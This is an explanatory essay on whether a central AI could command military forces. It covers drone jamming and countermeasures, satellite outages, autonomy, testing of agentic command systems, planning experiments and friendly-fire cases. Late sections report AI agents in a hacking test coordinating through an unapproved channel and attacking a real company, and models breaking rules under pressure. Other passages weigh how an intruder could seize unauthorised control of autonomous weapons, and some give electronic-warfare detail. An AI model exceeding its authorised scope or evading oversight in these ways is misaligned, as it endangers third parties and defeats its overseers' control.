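Jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out the signal meant for it. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer whose unit operates jammers near Kyiv compares a drone's control signal to a song. A jammer can drown out the song with a bigger loudspeaker, or play a second rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two.

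In open space, a simple formula compares the two signals at the receiver:

J/S = (Pj·Gj)/(Ps·Gs) × (ds/dj)²

J is the jamming power at the receiver, and S is the power of the wanted signal there. Pj and Ps are the transmitter powers of the jammer and the sender. Gj and Gs are their antenna gains, meaning how much more strongly each antenna transmits towards the receiver than one that radiates equally in all directions. dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. The distances are squared because a signal spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance.

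If a drone is 10 kilometres from its controller and 1 kilometre from a jammer, and both transmitters have the same power and antenna gain, the first fraction is 1 and J/S is (10/1)², or 100. Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm, which gives 20 dB. The controller would need a hundred times as much power just to match the jammer, and the enemy can easily locate a transmitter that strong.

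The formula assumes that both signals use the same frequencies, that nothing blocks either signal and that the drone's antenna is equally sensitive in both directions. Near the ground, signals often weaken at closer to the fourth power of distance, which could raise the jammer's advantage to 10,000 to 1. A hill between the jammer and the drone would reduce that advantage.

The same jammer is less effective against the drone's video, because jamming works on receivers and the video's receiver is with the pilot. If the jammer is 1 kilometre beyond the drone, it is 11 kilometres from that receiver, and with equal power the ratio is only 0.83. But power is seldom equal. A small drone might transmit with 1 watt and a vehicle-mounted jammer with 100, which raises the ratio to 83.

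Video is also harder to protect from jamming. A radio can spread a slow message across a wide band, and a receiver that has the spreading pattern can reassemble the message while the jamming stays scattered. The advantage is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. In a band 10 megahertz wide, an order sent at 1,000 bits a second gains a factor of 10,000, enough to survive a jammer a hundred times stronger than the signal. Video at 2 million bits a second gains only a factor of 5, which is too little to survive the same jammer.

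Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports much the same from Ukraine, where interference with control links had not disabled the small-drone fleet but video remained a serious weakness on both sides. This could leave a central AI able to get orders to its forces but unable to see what they were moving into.

### What the countermeasures cost

A directional antenna concentrates the controller's signal towards the drone. One with a gain of 100 would divide the ratio in the worked example by 100, bringing it to 1. Its beam would be only about 20 degrees wide, so the antenna would have to track a moving drone, and a commander with drones on every side would need several beams.

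A receiver can also use an antenna that picks up very little from the jammer's direction. Russia's Kometa units, which protect satellite navigation on drones from interference, rely on foreign chips. Ukraine's military intelligence agency identified 37 foreign components in them in October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent, and said that sanctions were causing the manufacturer supply problems.

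Frequency hopping forces a jammer to guess which frequency a radio will use next. According to *NCW 101*, Link 16 radios change frequency about 77,000 times a second among 51 frequencies. A jammer that covers all 51 has to divide its power among them, which cuts the 100-to-1 advantage to about 2 to 1. If it concentrates on one frequency, it spoils only one hop in 51, which error correction can repair. Following the hops is also hard, because each lasts about 13 microseconds and a radio wave travels less than 4 kilometres in that time. If the path from transmitter to receiver by way of the jammer is at least 4 kilometres longer than the direct path, the jamming signal always arrives after the hop has ended.

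Frequency hopping requires every radio to have the same secret pattern and an accurate clock. ADBR reports that the most common reason a unit fails to join a Link 16 net is that its users have loaded the wrong cryptographic key. Cheap drones often lack frequency hopping. When Jajcay served, most used unencrypted analogue radio, and as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

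Relays shorten the distance the signal has to cover. If a second drone hovers 2 kilometres from the first and repeats the controller's signal at the same power, the ratio in the example drops from 100 to 4. But the relay uses extra capacity, and the enemy can shoot it down or jam it.

Russia has built relays into its Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer manufacturer Kvertus, writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that wrecks from the second half of 2025 contained cameras and mesh modems, radios that relay each other's data. This equipment let operators steer the drones into moving trains.

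A drone controlled through fibre-optic cable needs no radio link. It unwinds a thread thinner than fishing line, which carries commands and video. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates the first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia was fighting Ukraine's incursion into its Kursk region. The Ukrainian force there depended on one supply road, which Russian fibre-optic drones watched and attacked until Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

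A pilot can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle in the cable, which can also snag on branches. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and most units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres.

Fibre has also become expensive. Its price has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), so the cable for one drone with a 30-kilometre range can cost almost $1,000. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) said in May that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to $2,500. A whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine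 gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

The fibre cable ends at a ground station a short drive behind the front, so a central AI in a distant data centre still needs another link to that station, which an enemy can jam or cut.

### Drones lost to jamming in Ukraine

Jajcay recorded the outcomes of his team's drone flights in the Donbas. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of them, his own side's jammers about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent. In total, about 37 per cent of flights were lost to radio-link problems, while 43 per cent hit their target and exploded.

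These are one team's figures from one sector, and he doesn't say how many flights they cover. They may overstate the risk, since his commanders sometimes insisted on flying where jammers were almost certainly on. But they leave out missions the team refused because of interference, weather or faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

The losses to friendly jamming show one limit of running a whole force from one place. Ukrainian infantry and vehicle crews carried small jammers and switched them on when they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. A central AI could schedule the large jammers around its own drones, but it couldn't stop frightened soldiers from using the small ones.

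Units that operate jammers report much higher success. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), posted for the day that honours electronic warfare specialists, claims up to 95 per cent in the corps' sector, which is a best case. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* reports a count equal to about 37 drones a day, but calculating a loss rate would also require the number that flew. Jajcay had less reason to overstate jamming's success, so his 31 per cent is probably the better guide to radio-controlled FPV drones at that time.

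Serhiy Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, estimates that jamming around Kyiv diverted about 40 per cent of the Russian drones that attacked in early autumn 2026. *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) reports his estimate from the news agency EFE. It isn't directly comparable with Jajcay's figure, because many of these drones steered by satellite navigation and had no link to a pilot that jamming could break.

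Fibre-optic drones have not replaced radio-controlled ones, even though jamming is so effective. An official at a Ukrainian military centre told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* gives an estimate by Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces that 15 to 20 per cent of Russian FPV drones were fibre-optic in mid-2025. Some Ukrainian pilots thought the Russian share had since grown much larger.

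Deliveries of fibre-optic drones were still rising in the spring of 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 374,000 under its procurement agency's contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 it had already received more than 92 per cent as many that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The soldier who complained about the price in May said he saw fewer of them at the front than before. He may have been describing his own sector, or the higher prices may not yet have reduced the ministry's deliveries.

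Countermeasures don't last long. The officer near Kyiv said that his unit can suddenly lose the ability to bring down a type of drone, even overnight, when Russian engineers change the drone's software or hardware. Pilots on both sides have moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which his equipment can't reach. When he needed around 150 units of one item built on American chips, he got only twelve, after waiting ten or eleven months.

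### When the satellite service stops

Starlink avoids much of the jamming problem. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, calls it almost impossible to jam. But the service can fail internally or its owner can switch it off, and either can disconnect every unit that depends on it.

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reported that Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed the outage on a failure of internal software services that run the core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that evening that the service was down "across the entire front". According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*, he said that crews had carried out combat missions without a video feed.

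The US Navy also lost contact with two dozen unmanned boats in a separate outage that August, leaving them adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Navy documents that Jeans reviewed for Reuters. Intermittent connection losses had disrupted another series of tests in the preceding weeks, but the documents didn't make the cause clear.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Jeans that the benefits of a service as cheap and widely available as Starlink outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems right when a navy loses an hour of testing. But an hour without orders could decide a battle, so the case for Starlink would then depend on what the boats did while cut off.

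SpaceX and Ukraine cut off Russia's access to Starlink. SpaceX never officially sold the service in Russia, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries, registered them to front men and used them to relay drone video. By the end of 2025 they were mounting terminals on drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the lines. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then announced a whitelist of terminals. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked the terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine.

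Ukrainian and Russian accounts of how losing Starlink affected Russian forces contradict each other. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian communications had suffered and that assaults had declined along parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). In a statement carried by blue News (2026), the Russian defence ministry said that two weeks without Starlink had not affected its drone troops. The statement outraged pro-Russian war bloggers, who had been complaining of massive outages. The ministry's denial is hard to believe, because bloggers who support Russia had little reason to invent the problem.

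The block's effect on territory is less certain. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine afterwards retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since summer 2023. Ukraine was also improving its tactics at the time, and nobody has separated the effects of the two. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) claims only that the block was already weakening long-range Russian strikes on supply lines but probably wouldn't stop strikes closer to the front.

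Russian units had other links to fall back on, though Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* notes that these are easier to jam. Russia is also building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Dima reports that about 46 of the 220 to 250 satellites needed for full coverage were working in early December 2026.

A government that wanted an AI to command its forces would therefore be better off owning its satellites, or at least buying from several suppliers. The whitelist is an obstacle to someone who has seized control without authority, because whoever runs the register can disconnect the intruder's terminals if they can identify them.

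### Fighting without a link

Weapons with enough onboard autonomy don't need the link, and engineers are adding more autonomy because of jamming. Some of Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, already use a camera and onboard software to close in on a target that a pilot has chosen, even if jamming cuts the connection on the way. A navigation system called Susanin compares the ground below with stored images, so the drone can navigate without satellite signals. Beskrestnov says the system is still not very accurate.

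Drones that choose their own targets are further off. Filimonov wrote in January 2026 that developers were testing drones that could find and strike targets without an operator, but that no mass-produced model had appeared in 2025. Ukraine has since used the Hornet, which can attack semi-autonomously and has a range of up to 200 kilometres, against supply vehicles far behind the Russian front.

Autonomy defeats much of the jamming, but the central commander can no longer control the weapon once the link is cut. For example, an AI might send ten autonomous drones against ten lorries that seem to be carrying ammunition. The drones need half an hour to arrive, and jamming cuts their links soon after launch. Ten minutes later, a new photograph shows that two of the lorries are ambulances, but the AI can't correct the target list. It also can't recall the drones if the two sides agree a ceasefire,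 or reassign them if artillery destroys the column first.

The attack itself is also less effective if the drones can't communicate with each other. If each picks a lorry at random, some will choose the same one, and on average they will hit only 6.5 of the ten (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)). The AI could prevent this by assigning a different lorry to each drone before launch, which works as long as the lorries stay where they were or the software can tell them apart.

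If the link to a drone is lost, the centre can still control it through the instructions loaded before take-off. These can set the area, the type of target, the time to stop and an order of priority. They can also include conditions for situations the centre has foreseen, such as not attacking any vehicle marked with a red cross. Such instructions are still a form of central command and can be very detailed, but they are only as good as the AI's prediction of the next half hour.

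One of the instructions has to tell the drone what to do when it loses the link, and both simple options, turning back and flying on, are risky. If the drone turns back, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. The unit near Kyiv switched its jammer on and off, so that a drone kept turning back and coming forward, circling in one place until it ran out of fuel. If the drone flies on, it may attack something its commander would have spared. Some drones have software that chooses between the two. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that can either return home or continue through the jamming until it regains satellite navigation.

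In 2026, Russia twice changed how it guided its drones in attacks on Kyiv, within a few months, to get around Ukrainian jamming. As Ukraine got better at jamming satellite navigation, Russia switched to steering the drones by radio in real time, which made its October strikes on bridges and depots more effective. Ukraine then began to jam the radio links too, and the drones wandered over the city searching for a signal, which gave the air defences more time to shoot them down. Russia responded by programming them to keep flying without one. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko told EFE that they now fly several kilometres further after losing contact and come down wherever they are, perhaps on a market or a block of flats. This loss of control matters little to an attacker who doesn't mind where the drone lands, but much more to a commander who needs to hit one particular bridge or avoid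 the houses next to it.

A weapon without a continuous link can still receive some orders. A recall order is so short that a transmitter can spread it across a wide range of frequencies and repeat it many times, and a drone can listen for it without sending anything that would reveal its position. Many recalls would probably get through jamming that stops all video, but some would not, and without replies from the drones the AI wouldn't know which had obeyed.

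Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that armed forces should not build digital technology fully into every weapon, because they can never be sure of controlling their networks. Weapons that need no connection would keep working through jamming and outages, but a central AI could reach them only through their crews.

Onboard autonomy makes unauthorised control harder to stop. An intruder who has to steer drones by radio needs the link for the whole flight, so the rightful commanders can jam it or have the satellite service cut off. If the drones are autonomous and the intruder can load instructions into them, the intruder needs access only until takeoff. Jamming after that no longer helps the commanders and may block their own attempts to recall the drones.

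## How reliable an AI commander's decisions are

A central AI that loses contact with its drones soon after launch can't correct a mistake in their orders, so the orders have to be right before take-off. Nobody has measured how often an AI commander would be right, because no armed force has announced that it uses one. The nearest evidence comes from AI that advises commanders, from planning experiments and from accidents with older automated weapons.

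### What AI does for commanders now

US commanders already use the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The software gathers intelligence from many sources and displays it on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video. The user selects a box, sees which nearby weapons could strike the target, and compares them by measures such as how soon each could strike. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

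Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, would automate more of the searching, because its agents scan military systems without being asked. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to MeriTalk, the agents will also speed up tasks that staff now coordinate by hand across several systems.

People will still decide on targets, but AI agents will narrow the choice by selecting which options to show them. If agents examine 200 possible targets and show a commander three, the commander may never hear about the other 197. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent that chooses which databases to search also determines what information the commander has to reason with, so it holds part of the power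 to decide.

Officers may also have too little time to judge the options. Army leaders say they want AI in command to let humans make decisions "at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns about the power and governance of software agents persisted after the announcement. A month before the launch, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Hindustan Times, *AI vs humans in battlefield*).

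The Pentagon has responded to such worries by promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues doubt that current testing methods can support that promise.

### Why an AI commander is hard to test

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions that underlie these practices and that AI agents weaken. They grouped the assumptions under four headings: whether testers can specify the system's behaviour, whether that behaviour stays stable, whether tests of the parts apply to the whole, and whether a person can supervise the result. If the assumptions fail, a system can legitimately pass every test and still behave differently in service.

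Testers can't try every situation, so they group situations in which they expect the same behaviour and try one or two from each group. To do this, they need to know beforehand which differences matter. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI tracks all the units in a theatre of war and proposes reassignments. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another moves the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attackers exposed. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester may group them together and try only the harmless one. Agents make grouping harder because they choose their own sources of information and because engineers can connect them to new tools after the test.

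An AI agent remembers earlier work, so its behaviour can change while its software stays the same. Testers' assumption that the system they examined in March is still the same system in June can therefore be wrong. Suppose an AI maintains the picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. It hands over its own inferences together with real sightings, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Current practice doesn't call for a new test, because the software version hasn't changed. Even without a change in memory, a planning AI may give two staffs different plans for the same problem, so a single test run is weak evidence.

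A change in the AI's priorities is particularly hard to judge because the target list doesn't show the reason for it. If the AI moves a bridge to the bottom of the list, it may have taken account of new intelligence or misread what the human commander wants.

An AI commander would probably consist of many agents, and tests of each one may not apply to the group. Richard and colleagues describe a planning scenario in which one agent works out supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection, while a coordinating agent merges their work. The plans may each be sound but assume different positions for the same troops. Human planners often discover such conflicts when they talk to each other, and the coordinating agent replaces those conversations. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe answers from two AI models less than 3 per cent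 of the time when they attacked each alone, but 43 per cent of the time when they combined the two. This shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, though the attackers chose that combination to cause harm, so the figure isn't an estimate for a military system.

The Pentagon's promise depends most on the assumption that officers can supervise the AI. An AI that reassigns units continuously sets the pace of its supervisor's work and makes the most proposals when the fighting is heaviest and the officer has least time. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues therefore want armed forces to record how often officers reject a proposal, and why. Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*,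 a fighter pilot in a Pentagon test some years ago switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The paper's first remedy is for testers to certify an AI for one role under stated conditions, rather than for command in general. Makers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads and weather their cars can handle. Testers would also examine each step the AI took as well as its final plan, and repeat every test to learn how much the results vary. Separate software would check the most dangerous actions against fixed rules and block any that broke them.

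Other remedies would apply after the system enters service. Engineers could keep an unchanged copy of the tested AI, give it some of the information the working system receives, and measure how far the two have diverged. Test results would expire under stated conditions, and adding an agent to a group would require the whole group's approval to be reviewed again. A named authority would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

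These remedies also have weaknesses. Examining every step is laborious, so testers would like to use another AI as the judge. But one study cited in the paper found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised a judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The paper also leaves the problem of supervision to later research on human performance.

Richard and colleagues mostly infer the problems from how agents and testing methods work, and did not test a command system. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a claim that an AI commander is 99 per cent reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable one would be.

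### The Air Force's battle-plan experiments

Some figures come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025 and lasted two weeks, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Developers wrote many of the software tools during the event. According to Breaking Defense, officials said that people using the tools dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that machine errors were "on par with human error".

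The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing an aircraft and a weapon for each target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this job and then built software to help them. Crews with the software competed against crews without it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, so the software was about 400 times faster per option.

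Some of the software's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the project for the Space Force, told The War Zone that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target. A planner in a hurry could easily miss this, because the weapon would be the right choice on a clear day. Claude blamed such mistakes on the developers having had two weeks to write the software, and expected later versions to do better. He still wanted a person to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

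Air University's official account, *air force experiments with ai boosts battle management speed accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software's accuracy as equal to that of people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. According to the account, a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent, but the experiment did not measure the higher figure. At 70 per cent validity, 6,000 recommendations would include 1,800 bad ones, and at 90 per cent they would still include 600.

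Checking the options takes away much of the gain in speed. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each option. Ten options from the software then take a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for three options from people. The officer has more options but decides only about a third sooner. To get the full speed, an armed force would have to skip the checks or give them to other software.

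The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the best result for AI. Tools from six companies and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain were tested on the same problems, including planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. The humans took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their plans viable. The U.S. Air Force's *human machine teaming in battle management a collaborative effort across borders* reports that the AI systems took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable.

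Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the human planners were at a disadvantage. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but not ships or satellites, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure the planners forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use, but a commander in a real war would not be given such an orderly briefing.

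The 97 per cent figure also applies to only one of six tools, and it measures only one part of planning. Ohlund said that no tool was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating possible plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step were 97 per cent reliable and any failure spoiled the plan, about 67 per cent of plans would be usable (0.97¹³).

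The experiments have continued in 2026 with larger teams. After one in May that combined several tools, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though his team was still analysing the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later one that put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew and measured the operators' workload. Faster decisions and lighter workloads are useful, but they don't show how many of the plans would have worked.

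### How small errors add up

An AI commander would have to make many decisions in a row. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 decisions are all right is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If an independent check catches nine errors in ten, one decision in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰). Over 1,000 checked decisions, it falls to about 37 per cent again.

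Few military plans need every decision to be right. An army can survive a lorry sent down the wrong road, and a commander can correct many errors once they are noticed. When a single error can kill civilians or friendly troops, the expected number of errors matters more than the chance of making none. Officers of the XVIII Airborne Corps hoped to process 5,000 targets a day. At that volume, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 50 wrong targets a day, or five with the checks.

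Unreliability is less of an obstacle to a person or an AI that seizes control without authority for a short attack than to a government that wants an AI to run a war. A short attack may need far fewer correct decisions. If each decision has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, ten decisions will all be correct about 90 per cent of the time. The attacker may also be willing to accept mistakes such as hitting the wrong building.

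These calculations assume that errors are independent, but in a chain of agents they usually aren't, because each agent works from the previous one's output. For example, one agent may describe a house as a possible enemy headquarters. The next may shorten this to "enemy headquarters" in a summary, and a third may put the house on a target list. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can appear more authoritative each time another agent passes it on.

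The checks may not be independent either. If the checking software uses the same model as the planner, it will probably miss some of the same things. Suppose the checker misses half of the planner's errors for this reason, and catches nine in ten of the rest. The error rate after checking is then 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the chance that 100 decisions are all correct is 58 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

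### One mistake across the whole force

A common-mode failure occurs when one fault disables or misleads many units at once because they share a component, a model or a data source. If 100 artillery batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of firing at a wrong target, and their errors are independent, an average of one battery will be wrong on each occasion, and more than five will be wrong at once on fewer than one occasion in 1,000.

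If all 100 batteries take their targets from the same AI and share all its errors, one battery in a hundred is still wrong on average. But all 100 are now right 99 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent when their errors were independent, and all 100 are wrong the other 1 per cent. A general who looked only at the record of successes might prefer the shared AI, but an army that can usually recover from one battery's mistake might not recover from a hundred at once.

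The error with the infrared weapons shows how this could happen. A planner who overlooks cloud when planning for one squadron wastes some of that squadron's missiles, but an AI that makes the same mistake when planning for every squadron sends them all out at once with weapons that can't find their targets.

Agent Network could create this kind of dependence. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants to make agents available through a common network so that units don't each build their own tools. Sharing saves money and lets engineers correct an error everywhere with one update. But a bad update, or an attacker who gets into the shared software, can also affect every unit at once.

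Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers, because systems built on one or two AI models can fail together. For the latest DASH experiment, the Air Force's research laboratory built government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in the same environment. An armed force could use such software to compare two models' plans and send disagreements to an officer. But different companies' models may have been trained on much of the same material and share some weaknesses. They may also use the same faulty data. If the shared map shows an enemy battalion in the wrong village, every model that relies on the map will plan an attack on that village.

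### Two friendly-fire cases

Armed forces have already had accidents in which automation, identification equipment and data sharing failed together. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, and its pilot died.

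The British board of inquiry found that several separate weaknesses contributed to the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the Tornado's flight path met the software's broad criteria for one. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic.

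The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew made the decision, but almost all their information came from the system whose classification they needed to check.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's identification equipment, the poor sharing of data between air defence units and the Patriot's largely automatic operation. Engineers had designed the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, and the board put the number of possible encounters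 in the millions. Even if there were only one million, two wrong shots would mean that the system avoided shooting down a friendly aircraft in 99.9998 per cent of them.

Better connections might have saved the Tornado, which is a fair argument for the networks that armed forces are building. But the cruiser USS Gettysburg had much better connections and still shot down a friendly jet. On 22 December 2024 it was escorting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. The cruiser's crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles, shot one down, and fired at a second but missed. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

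The US Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the network for sharing radar tracks between ships had both had problems. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team in the control room did not correct him. The investigation also criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of the carrier's group.

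If an AI in command of the Gettysburg had been given the flight schedule, it might have done better than the crew at accounting for the carrier's returning jets. But it would have received the same faulty identification data. If its designers had programmed it to treat a silent aircraft near the ship as hostile, it could have made the same mistake faster. A central AI could also have passed the faulty tracks to every other ship in the group.

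### Whether people would do better

People approved the shots in both of these cases, so an AI commander should be compared with a human staff that makes mistakes. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that small staffs with AI agents generate better options more quickly than today's large headquarters. The study still calls for officers who can check the AI's recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's chief AI office, which leads Agent Network, paid for the study.

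A hundred battery commanders seldom all make the same mistake at once, because they have different training and experience and see different things from where they stand. An average error rate does not measure this advantage of human staffs. Commanders can still share an error, such as believing a false intelligence report, but one who can see the village it describes may notice that it is wrong.

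AI models are also improving quickly, and a failure from 2025 may not recur in 2026. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR said its test tasks could no longer measure such long times reliably.

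Success half the time is a low standard for a commander. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task, and the risk of failure were the same in every minute, it would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, with no enemy trying to deceive the model. But if the task length for 99 per cent reliability grew at the same pace as METR's measure, it would reach several hours within a few years.

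A more capable model does not necessarily stay within its orders. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many leading models broke rules under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations were not reliably safer. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

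In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were not military agents, and their task was to hack, but not to attack a real company.

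The attack took skill and coordination, which a government would also want in an AI commander. An AI that combined them with the same disregard for limits could flawlessly plan a strike on a target that nobody had authorised. Checking only whether the plan would work would not catch this, so a government would also need to check whether the AI had permission.

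## Central and distributed control when parts of the network fail

Even an AI that plans well and stays within its limits cannot command weapons if the enemy destroys the computer it runs on or the relays that carry its orders. An armed force can guard against this by giving the AI spare computers and more connections. It can also let weapons and crews make more decisions among themselves. American engineers worked on both approaches during the Cold War.

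### SAGE and its direction centres

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an American air defence system that used central computers to direct fighters and missiles against Soviet bombers. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the Air Force set up to design it, a low-flying bomber could pass between widely spaced radars by staying below their horizon. The Air Force therefore needed many radars close together and a way to combine their reports. In 1951 a panel of scientists endorsed a centralised system built around a fast digital computer.

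In SAGE, radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a computer at a direction centre. The computer tracked each aircraft, operators selected targets on a screen with a light-sensing gun, and the computer calculated a course for an interceptor. In one early test, it sent the course by data link straight to the autopilot of a B-26 aircraft. The pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot finish the interception. SAGE later guided Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles too.

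In the first full tests, between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 aircraft attacked Boston, and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent against them succeeded. By 1957 the prototype's success rate was almost 100 per cent, as long as it didn't have to direct more interceptors than it could handle. In 1953 it could direct ten at a time. A central commander can therefore fail even when all its equipment works, because an attack is too large for it to manage.

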